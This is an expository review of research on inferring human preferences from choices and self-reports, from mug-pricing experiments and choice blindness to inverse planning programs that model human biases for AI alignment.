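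A later experiment, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University, separated reluctance to spend money from reluctance to part with a mug. Sellers owned a mug and marked the prices at which they would sell it, and buyers marked the prices at which they would buy one. Choosers owned nothing and marked, for each amount of money, whether they would rather have the money or a mug. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers, so nearly all of the gap between sellers and buyers came from the owners' reluctance to part with their mugs.

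A seller and a chooser face the same decision, whether to go home with a mug or with the money. One can still call their choices consistent by treating "going home without a mug" and "giving up my mug" as different outcomes, since an outcome includes everything about it that the person cares about. That seems reasonable, but the observer then has to know what each person already regards as her own, and few records include that information.

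If the shepherd felt about his sheep as these sellers felt about their mugs, the least barley he would accept for a sheep would be more than twice the amount he would consider as good as a sheep if he owned neither. The sale would give sound bounds on how much barley he would need to part with a sheep, but would badly overstate how much he would give to acquire one. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expected no such gap for goods that people hold only to resell, so it should not affect the Assyrian merchants' sales of tin.

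The observer also cannot correct the problem by halving every selling price. In *Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (2017), Jonathan Chapman and colleagues collected buying and selling prices for a lottery from a representative sample of 3,000 Americans. The two prices were barely related, so people who asked a high price to sell the lottery were not especially likely to offer a high price to buy it.

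### Confusion or attachment

Some economists suspected that participants had misunderstood the procedure. In a common version, the owner names the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the draw is at least as high as her price, she sells at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the mug. She does best by naming her true minimum, but she may not realize this. Suppose she would accept $3 but asks for $5, as people do when they haggle. If the draw is $4, she keeps a mug worth $3 to her instead of selling it for $4.

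Knetsch used this method in a second experiment. Students who owned chocolate bars valued them at $1.83 each on average, while students who had received dollar bills valued the bars at $0.90. He first checked that the students understood the method by asking for the lowest whole-dollar price they should accept for a ticket worth $2.50. In four other groups, more than a quarter of the students answered incorrectly, so he ended the session.

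In *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) combined precautions that earlier experimenters had mostly used separately, including extensive training and paid practice. With all of them in place, mug owners did not ask significantly more than buyers offered.

Participants in the original experiment had practised by pricing lotteries, and the gap between buying and selling prices was still there in those rounds. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, argued that the lottery rounds were themselves the training, with no training before them, and that many of the prices in them were irrational. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and again found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries. But Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler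 (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, used the same kind of training and still found a gap for mugs, even among people who had never named a price plainly against their own interest in the practice rounds.

Confusion probably explains part of the gap between buying and selling prices, but not all of it. The Cornell students filled in almost identical forms for tokens and mugs, and they priced the tokens correctly. But a token's value is stated, whereas someone unsure what a mug is worth to her may ask for a high price out of a habit of haggling. However much of the gap is due to confusion, an observer of real trades has much the same difficulty inferring people's values, because sellers aren't trained before they name a price.

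### Dealers and hunter-gatherers

Real markets may give people the practice that Plott and Zeiler gave their subjects in the laboratory. At a sports-card show in Florida, the economist John List repeated Knetsch's exchange with 74 dealers and 74 other visitors, using two pieces of baseball memorabilia. He reported in 2003 that the dealers swapped about 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected if ownership made no difference, and the other visitors about 23%. Visitors who were frequent traders behaved much like the dealers.

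People who don't grow attached to things may be more likely to become dealers in the first place. To address this objection, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave participants market experience himself and concluded that experience alone can remove the endowment effect.

In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. They gave each of 91 Hadza adults one of two packets of biscuits and offered to swap it for the other, then did the same with two lighters. Some participants lived near the village of Mangola, where tourists come to buy bows and arrows, and others lived in remote camps that tourists seldom reach. People in the remote camps swapped 53% of the time, compared with 25% near Mangola.

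The experimenters picked each person's item at random, so half the people should have started with the one they liked less. Plott and Zeiler had argued in 2007 that people may take a gift as a hint that it is the better item, or keep it because it is already in their hands. For some participants, the experimenters therefore tossed the coin in plain view and did not let them hold an item before deciding.

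The people with the most market experience and those with the least both swapped freely. Apicella and colleagues caution that markets may not explain the attachment they found near Mangola, because the Hadza there had also met new goods and watched how Westerners behave. Sharing might also matter, since the Hadza divide food almost evenly and anyone with two knives can expect someone to demand one. People may therefore have less reason to hold on to a particular thing.

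An observer who counts trades needs to know how readily the people he is watching swap for an item they prefer. If half the people near Mangola preferred the item they did not have, only half of those swapped, so a count of trades would miss the other half. In the remote camps, the count would miss almost none of them. Nobody can run this test on Cree hunters of the 1730s or Bronze Age shepherds.

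### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can also contradict themselves about things they don't own, if someone asks about the same two options in two ways. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used this pair of bets, among others:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 35 in 36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

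Suppose a woman chooses a safe bet over a long shot. When asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $3.50 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot. If those prices accurately reflect what the bets are worth to her, she prefers the long shot, which contradicts her choice.

A trader could make money from this. If she holds the long shot, he offers her the safe bet in exchange, and she accepts. He buys the safe bet from her for $3.50, then sells her the long shot for $5, provided she will pay as much to buy it as she would ask to sell it. She now holds the bet she started with and has lost $1.50. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu did much the same to participants in an experiment reported in 1990, and most people stopped contradicting themselves after a few rounds.

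The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had discovered the pattern, which they called preference reversal. In their 1971 paper, 173 students considered six pairs of bets like this one. Of these, 127 (73%) priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same pattern among gamblers who staked their own money at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas.

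Grether and Plott wrote in 1979 that they had designed their experiments to discredit this work as applied to economics. They suspected, among other things, that people had not bothered to think because little was at stake. They paid one group a flat fee and let the other play for real money. People in the flat-fee group who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, compared with 70% in the real-money group.

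Random slips don't explain these reversals. If people slipped in the same way when choosing and when pricing, the two kinds of reversal would be about equally common. When the bets were for real money, Grether and Plott counted 69 cases in which someone chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and 22 in which someone chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher. An observer who uses one set of utilities to fit the Boltzmann choice rule to both the choices and the prices will therefore fit at least one of them badly.

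In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman identified the usual cause of the contradiction. They added direct choices between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices, such as $4 for the woman above. If she takes $4 over the long shot, her $5 price was too high. If she takes the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safe bet, her preferences are circular. About two-thirds of the reversals came purely from overpricing the long shot, and only a tenth were circular. People probably overprice it because, when they have to answer in dollars, they start from the $16 prize and don't come down far enough.

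Economists still argue about whether people overvalue long shots because they like them or because they find them hard to value. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea showed people a set of boxes, some with money in them. In the gamble, they would get the contents of one box picked at random. In the riskless version, they would get the average of all the boxes, so they could calculate the right price. They overpriced the riskless version in much the same way as the gamble. In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues replied that about three-quarters of Oprea's participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. The rest priced the riskless version roughly correctly and still overvalued the long shots. If the reply is right, people overvalue long shots at least partly because they like them.

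In old records, it matters whether a person named a price or responded to one. A seller who opens the bidding has to put a number on his goods, as in the pricing task. A shopper who takes or leaves a tin at a marked price only has to choose, and Tversky and his co-authors found choices less distorted than prices. Bartering one good for another is also a choice, and a man could rank two goods one way when he barters and the other way when he prices them in silver.

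### Consistent answers to one kind of question

When the form of the question stays the same, people do much better. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each decision, a person divided money between two accounts, knowing that a fair coin would determine which one paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed with each decision.

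The average score on Afriat's efficiency index was 0.88, so choices were on average about 12% of the budget away from perfect consistency. Random choices would score much lower. Scores were higher among people with more education and income, and among the young. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth. This suggests that consistency in the test is related to how people make decisions outside it, though wealth and consistency could share a cause.

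A person can score high while making very odd choices. Someone who puts everything into the second account regardless of the exchange rate acts as if only money in that account were worth having, so she never contradicts herself and scores 1. But when she could have had an even chance of €20 from the first account, she takes an even chance of €10 from the second. Choi and his co-authors found that scores fell under a harder test that detects such choices. Because the accounts were equally likely to pay, they added to each person's record a copy with the accounts switched and checked whether the combined record was still consistent.

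Their result doesn't conflict with preference reversal either, because all 25 decisions had the same form. A woman could be perfectly consistent within 25 choice questions and within 25 pricing questions, and still rank bets differently in the two sets.

In an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003), students' social security numbers affected what they would pay. Students whose last two digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better of two wines above the worse. An irrelevant number seemed to set the level of their prices but not the order. Later attempts to reproduce this anchoring, including one by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis in 2012, found much weaker effects or none. The size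 of the distortion is therefore doubtful, though a consistent set of prices can still be too high overall.

### Preferences made in the asking

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded from such experiments that people often have no ranking ready when asked for one. They build it on the spot, using whatever method the question suggests. For example, they attend to the odds when choosing between bets but to the prize when naming a price. On this view, there was no earlier ranking for the two answers to distort or for an observer to recover.

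This is too strong as a claim about preferences in general. The experimenters deliberately matched the two bets above, which differ by a cent in average value. Nobody reverses between $16 and $4, or between soup and a tin of paint. Slovic didn't deny that people hold some values firmly. His view fits best where options are close or unfamiliar, which is also where Russell's assumption that people make the obvious choice doesn't help.

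Plott's more ambitious answer, proposed in 1996, is that people do have underlying preferences and discover them through practice and feedback. List's traders and Chu and Chu's participants fit this account. But the fact that practice makes people's answers consistent doesn't prove that the answers reflect preferences they had beforehand. A man who keeps losing $1.50 will learn to change his prices to match his choices, but different lessons might have taught him to change his choices instead. To tell whether practice reveals preferences or creates them, an experimenter would have to give similar people different kinds of practice and see whether they end up with the same ranking.

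In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid having to decide which setting reveals what a person values. They count one option as better than another for a person only if she never picks the second when the first is available, in any setting. Suppose someone picks a mug over $2 and $8 over a mug whether or not she already owns the mug, but her choice between the mug and $5 depends on whether she owns it. Their rule ranks the mug above $2 and below $8 but does not rank it against $5.

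The rule can't rank options in a circle, even for a person whose choices form one. Suppose a woman picks the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safe bet. If she then has to choose from all three and picks the safe bet, she has picked it when $4 was available, so $4 no longer counts as better than the safe bet. Whichever option she picks, one of the three rankings is removed in this way.

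The drawback of this caution is that a single odd setting can remove a ranking that holds everywhere else, and with enough settings few rankings may remain. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. This solves the case of the "light" soup, which the rule would otherwise get wrong because the shopper buys the wrong tin in every shop. It doesn't help with the chocolate at the till, because she knows what a chocolate bar is. Bernheim and Rangel would leave the bar unranked, which is honest but doesn't help a shop designer decide where to put it.

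Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the idea that setting errors aside will uncover what a person really wants. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that behavioural economists tend to picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the economist's job is to work out what the inner agent would have chosen. They question whether there is any reason to believe that such an agent exists.

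In one example, a cafeteria customer takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. An economist who calls this an error would find it hard to say what the error is, because the customer has no false beliefs about cake and has made no mistake in logic. Someone with flawless reasoning and the same feelings might still find the cake more tempting when it is nearer. If so, removing every mistake of reasoning would leave two preferences where the economist expected one. In this report's terms, the customer has no reward function that stays the same across counters, and a better model of her planner would not produce one.

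The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied, in *On the Econ Within* (2016), that correcting for mistakes doesn't require any such agent. An economist can ask what a person would choose if she were better informed, and accept that sometimes there is no definite answer. Often there is one, as in the soup example. The woman wants her husband to eat less salt, and if someone explained the label, she would put the tin back and agree that she had made a mistake. All this is true even though she has no hidden rational self who prefers low-salt soup.

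Some people treat even abstract inconsistency as a mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which rules of consistency they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow, then showed them where their choices had broken those rules. Many revised the choices and kept the rules. This poses a difficulty for Infante and his co-authors, because the participants chose the standard themselves. The finding helps less with the cafeteria example, where a customer who has to give up either the cake or the fruit may not know which choice was the mistake.

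Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that a single utility function misrepresents human values even when nobody has made a mistake. People can't always weigh the things they care about against each other, so some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. After trying both jobs, Russell's sixteen-year-old might find neither librarianship nor mining better than the other. If the two were exactly equal to her, an extra £100 a year for librarians would make her prefer the library. It probably wouldn't, yet she would certainly take the better-paid library job over the same job at the old pay. No assignment of one number to each job can reproduce this pattern.

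The Boltzmann rule also gets her preferences wrong. If the £100 raise doesn't change how likely she is to pick each job, the rule implies that she places almost no value on £100, and so predicts that she would pick the worse-paid of two otherwise identical library jobs nearly half the time.

A fairly good technical reply is to represent her with several utility functions and say that she prefers one outcome to another only when all of them agree. All the functions rank the raise as an improvement, but they disagree about mining. Krishnamurthy recommends something similar for shoppers whose purchases fit many utility functions, though more data would narrow the set of functions for a shopper and would not narrow hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such richer representations help, but object that preferences come from a person's reasons and values, and that a set of rankings leaves out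 the reasons. Neuroscientists have also looked for a single scale of value in the brain, with mixed results.

For a narrow task, one function may be enough, as it was for most of the Dutch participants. But in a career choice, she has to take one job or the other. If she becomes a librarian, her employment record will look exactly like that of someone who had always preferred library work to a job in coal.

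## What people can report about their own preferences

The librarian's employment record can't show that she was torn between two jobs, but she could say so. Asking people what they want is easy, and it can reveal wants they have never had the chance to act on. But a sincere answer can mislead. A person may not know what caused her choice. She may know what she likes but have no words for it, in which case a good interviewer could help. Or she may not have a preference yet. Russell has never tasted a durian, so no interviewer could find out whether he likes it.

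### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

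Nisbett and Wilson argue that people don't observe the cause of their choice. Instead, they work out what would plausibly make someone prefer a pair of stockings, and position doesn't occur to them. Lack of vocabulary can't explain the omission, since anyone can say "it was on the right". Experiments on helping fit Nisbett and Wilson's account. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are other witnesses, but their participants insisted that the other witnesses had not influenced them. People who had only heard the experiments described also predicted that witnesses would make no difference, so the participants' reports about themselves were no more accurate than strangers' guesses.

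Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. The studies also can't show which individuals were wrong. In another study, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the words, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, so some of their reasons may have been correct.

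Later experiments have confirmed that position affects choices between identical things, though not always in the same direction. In *Order in Choice* (2009), Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues gave people several samples of the same wine without telling them the samples were identical, and people tended to prefer the first.

### The wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he secretly gave them the one they had rejected.

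Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) when they happened, and at most 26% when their later comments were counted. Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found the explanations for the wrong faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for the faces participants had chosen. Someone who had picked a blonde woman but was shown a dark-haired one might say he chose her for her dark hair. A few explanations clearly referred to the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

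People also often fail to notice when a food they chose is swapped for another. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the containers and asked them to sample their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when one jam was cinnamon-apple and the other bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

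Some of these people may have noticed and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that interviews after the photograph experiment had ruled this out. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a more direct test. In it, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the program showed them the wrong one on 8 of 30 trials. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but identified 84% of them after the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs again. The ten people who had never objected identified nearly seven of their eight swaps on average, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened more at swapped pictures, including those they had not objected to.

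This is good evidence that many people noticed, although a person's pupils might widen without them being aware that anything is wrong. The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people objected to 60% of the swapped faces, but afterwards they could identify only 29% of the swaps they had not objected to.

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, showed that whether people object to a swap depends partly on trust. They staged a computer failure mid-session, and an actor came to fix it. At the next swap, 44% of participants objected if the actor had seemed incompetent, compared with 11% if he had seemed competent. In a second experiment, people who had heard beforehand that the laboratory was unreliable also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened. Doubt therefore seems to have made people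 more willing to object, but perhaps no better at noticing swaps. Reluctance to object doesn't fully explain why people accept swaps, though. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, an online experiment, people still accepted some outcomes they had not chosen after being told to look out for them.

The original 13% probably underestimates how often people notice a swap, and it comes from choices that hardly mattered to them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. People are more likely to give confident reasons that had nothing to do with their choice when a researcher asks them to explain choices between things they have just encountered.

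### Reasons for liking jam

People who know what they like can still describe it badly, and trying to describe it may change their minds. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, some of the students wrote down why they felt as they did about each one. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' was 0.55 for those who only tasted and rated, and 0.11 for those who gave reasons.

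According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching summary of the study, Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons drew attention to conspicuous but irrelevant features. It is easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to say why it tastes good. A student who has written "lumpy" may then rate the jam lower for it, even though the lumps hadn't bothered her.

One objection is that experts have no authority over which jam a student likes. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that the opinions people form after giving reasons might even be better informed, so they used students' later satisfaction as the standard instead of expert opinion. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first given reasons were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later. This is stronger evidence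 of harm because it relies on the students' own judgement, but it still requires the normative assumption that the later opinion is the one that counts.

The jam study was small, but Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect in 243 students choosing courses. The evidence is weaker for the broader idea that people choose better without deliberating. In a large replication, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested the related claim that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after conscious thought, and found no such advantage.

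Asking people how they made a choice, instead of why, may help them describe it, because they think back to what they looked at and felt rather than coming up with a theory. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 choice-blindness study by Claire Petitmengin and others in which people detected 33% of swaps normally and 80% when an interviewer had helped them recall how they made the choice. A long interview may also make people more alert to tricks, so better recall may not account for the whole improvement.

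### Durian and other untried things

Neither kind of question would show whether Russell would like durian. If an interviewer pressed him, he could only guess, and a survey would record his guess in the same way as the answer of someone who has eaten durian every week for years.

Other people's experience can be a better guide to what someone will enjoy than that person's own imagination. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Those who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man predicted better than those who had seen his profile and photograph. This works when people's reactions are fairly similar. It would work badly for durian, which some people love and others hate, and Russell would learn more from one bite than from a hundred strangers. The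 sixteen-year-old has no such quick test, because a week in a library is a poor sample of a career.

Something similar may happen when a researcher asks which of two chatbot poems about a goldfish is better. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that training chatbots on such judgements assumes that the preferences exist.

### When reports are accurate

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to if they do so during the task or immediately afterwards. Reports become unreliable when the question comes late, asks for causes, or concerns something the person never attended to. Nisbett and Wilson had asked people about causes they had probably never thought about.

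Later evidence supports the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining one's thoughts. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task, whereas having to explain their thoughts changed their performance. To learn why a shopper picked a tin, an observer would therefore do better to have her talk as she scans the shelf than to ask her afterwards.

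In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that a fair test of what people know about their decisions must be reliable, sensitive enough to detect that knowledge, close in time to the decision, and relevant to what drove it. They argue that the stocking study fails on relevance. A shopper may have examined the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair that seemed at least as good as the last. Her choice would then depend on comparisons she could have reported, and position would matter only because it determined the order. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics have tested whether people know the causes of a decision process rather than whether they know the process itself.

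The objection defends the accuracy of people's reports about their feelings better than it defends predictions based on those reports. A shopper who says the last pair felt softer may be accurately reporting what she felt, but an observer who concludes that she would choose that pair wherever it was placed on the table will be wrong.

### What people say they would pay

Researchers can check what people say about their preferences by comparing the amount people say they would pay for a product with the amount they do pay. In *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt (2020) combined 77 studies that measured both and found that the stated amounts were 21% too high on average.

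Schmidt and Bijmolt also compared direct questions, such as "What is the most you would pay?", with indirect methods, in which people choose between imaginary products at various prices and the researcher calculates what they would pay. The indirect methods overstated real payments by more, although marketing researchers had generally assumed they were more accurate. In the experiments with bets, choices were less distorted than prices, but people choosing between imaginary products don't have to pay for them, just as people answering direct questions don't.

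People can exaggerate more about other goods. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) reviewed 28 studies, many of them about public goods such as environmental protection. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they actually paid, and in a few comparisons the ratio was far higher.

A shopper who overstates what she would pay for each tin of soup by 21% still ranks the tins correctly. If she would really pay £1 for one tin and £1.20 for another, she says £1.21 and £1.45. She misleads the observer only about how much she values soup compared with money. But 21% is an average over many studies, and nobody knows the right correction for a particular shopper.

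### Language models as interviewers

Interviews take time, so researchers have begun to use language models to conduct them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 question people for a few minutes about which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Different versions asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for people to judge. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers on new cases.

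The program often predicted people's preferences better from these interviews than from instructions they had written or examples they had labelled. People also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. This is useful if the considerations already mattered to them and they had forgotten to mention them. But the program may also have helped to create the preferences it then predicted. The experiment couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers checked the predictions against answers the same people gave after the interview.

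*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 2024) used a much longer interview, in which an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to answer questions from a large social survey as that person would. It matched about 69% of the person's actual answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81% of their earlier answers, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. A model given only basic facts such as age, sex and race did 71% as well.

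The interviews contained information about individuals, but most of the test compared what people said with other things they said. The model was less accurate at predicting how people would divide money in economic games. Neither experiment checked whether the interviews could predict what people buy or how pleased they are with it afterwards.

### Combining words and choices

Asking people is most useful for learning what they believe, such as what the woman in the supermarket thinks "light" means. It also reveals the shepherd's attachment to his dog and the widow's need for barley, which don't appear in any record of trade.

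An observer has to interpret words as carefully as choices. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell gives the example of someone who asks a program to make more space on a disk but doesn't want it to delete all the files.

The same error can also affect both what people say and what they choose. A shopper's mistaken belief about a label affects both which tin she buys and which she says she prefers. At the till, she reaches for chocolate and would say that she wants it, though at breakfast she would have said the opposite. The agreement between her words and her choice is weak confirmation of her preference, because the same mood produced both. When a smoker says he wants to stop and then buys another packet, the conflict doesn't show whether he was exaggerating when he spoke or lapsed when he bought it.

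Asking people what they want does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a person's policy includes everything she would say. If Kasparov wanted to lose at chess but always acted against his own goals, he would play winning moves and would also tell interviewers that he wanted to win. An observer who relies on what people say therefore has to assume that they mostly mean it. That assumption is reasonable when they describe a belief or a thought they have in mind, but much less so when they explain why they preferred one of four identical pairs of stockings.

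## Programs that infer preferences by modelling human errors

When a smoker says he wants to stop and then buys another packet, some researchers treat the conflict as evidence of what he wants. They model a planner with a particular human weakness, such as giving too much weight to the present, and compute what a person with that weakness would say and do under each reward function he might have. They then use Bayes' rule to infer what the smoker probably wants from what he said and did.

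Researchers call this inverse planning. The theorem that data alone cannot separate values from errors still applies, so the researcher has to supply a list of possible errors. The data can only favour some errors on that list over others.

### Cake tonight, health tomorrow

Suppose a woman can eat a slice of cake this evening, which is worth 6 to her, or skip it and feel healthier tomorrow, which is worth 10. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward one day away counts for half its value and a reward two days away for a third. Yesterday the cake was worth 6/2 = 3 and the health 10/3, or about 3.3, so she planned to skip the cake. This evening the cake is worth 6 and the health 10/2 = 5, so she eats it.

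An observer who sees only the empty plate, and assumes that she discounts steadily by a factor of 0.9 a day, infers that 6 is more than 0.9 times the value of health, so health is worth less than 6.7 to her. If he then learns about yesterday's plan, his model fails, because under steady discounting the plan means that health is worth more than 6.7.

A hyperbolic planner fits both facts. With k = 1, she eats the cake only if health is worth less than 12, and plans to skip it only if health is worth more than 9. The observer needs to know k to get these limits, but for any positive k, her plan implies that health is worth more than 6, so apart from the delay, she values it above the cake.

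He might object that she discounts the future at a steady rate and just made a mistake. He can use Bayes' rule to weigh that possibility too. Suppose he considers two planners and two values for health, thinks all four combinations are equally likely, and treats both the plan and the eating as Boltzmann choices with β = 1.

| Discounting | Value of health | Plans to skip | Eats anyway | Does both |
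|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 10% | 92% | 9% |
| Steady | 10 | 94% | 5% | 4% |
| Hyperbolic | 4 | 16% | 98% | 16% |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 58% | 73% | 43% |

If he sees only the eating, he should put the probability that health is worth 10 at 29%. If he also knows about the plan, it rises to 65%. An observer who considered only steady discounting would get 5% and then 32%, so even with both facts he would think she probably cares little about her health.

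The calculation doesn't show that the undiscounted values, 6 and 10, are the ones that matter, so someone who believed in living for the moment could accept every number in the table and still serve her the cake.

### Doughnuts on the way to the café

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that infers preferences from the paths imaginary people take around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at close range but disappointing overall. The walkers may be wrong about which shops are open. They may also discount hyperbolically, and only some foresee their own changes of mind.

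Alice takes the shortest path to a café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so if she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would probably have gone there. The program infers that Alice either chooses very erratically or gave in to a temptation she hadn't foreseen. If she gave in to temptation, she must value the café more than doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not much more, since she didn't keep walking.

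Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. She may have foreseen that they would tempt her. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have been heading there, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the café. The program gives each explanation a probability.

In a third case, a walker ends up at the doughnut shop twice and once takes the long way round to the café. A program that doesn't allow for temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

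The walkers are invented and have no true preferences to check the answer against, so the researchers compared the program with people. Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 27 (54%) thought the walker preferred the café. The program's figure is numerically close, but it measures confidence rather than a share of people, and guessing would also produce a share of about half.

The other experiments are better evidence. In one, 71 people wrote their own explanations for a walk like Alice's or Beth's, without knowing whether the walker had accurate beliefs. For both walks, people most often gave the three kinds of explanation that the program rated highest. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which shops were open and had gone to the café twice before, and they rated temptation the most plausible explanation.

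The program's explanations of strangers' behaviour are therefore much like people's, which suggests that it contains some of the normative assumptions people share. It can separate value from error only when the error is on its list. People may also be wrong about each other, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority.

### Learning the errors from data

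A list of errors can easily leave out the one that explains a person's behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this inference might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

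Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself by training a neural network on simulated people moving through mazes. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces behaviour. To avoid the theorem, they had to assume that a person plans the same way in similar surroundings. They also had to assume either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the mazes, or that the person is close to a perfect planner. When they assumed a near-perfect planner, they first trained the network to copy a perfect one, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

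They tested the methods on twelve simulated people. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident and some easily tempted, and half of the twelve were also prone to random slips. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 80% |
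| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86% |
| Learn the planner, starting from nothing | 3% |

Learning the planner raised scores by 7 to 10 points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. But the networks planned less accurately than an exact method. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, the exact method scored 98% and the networks just under 90%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning the biases.

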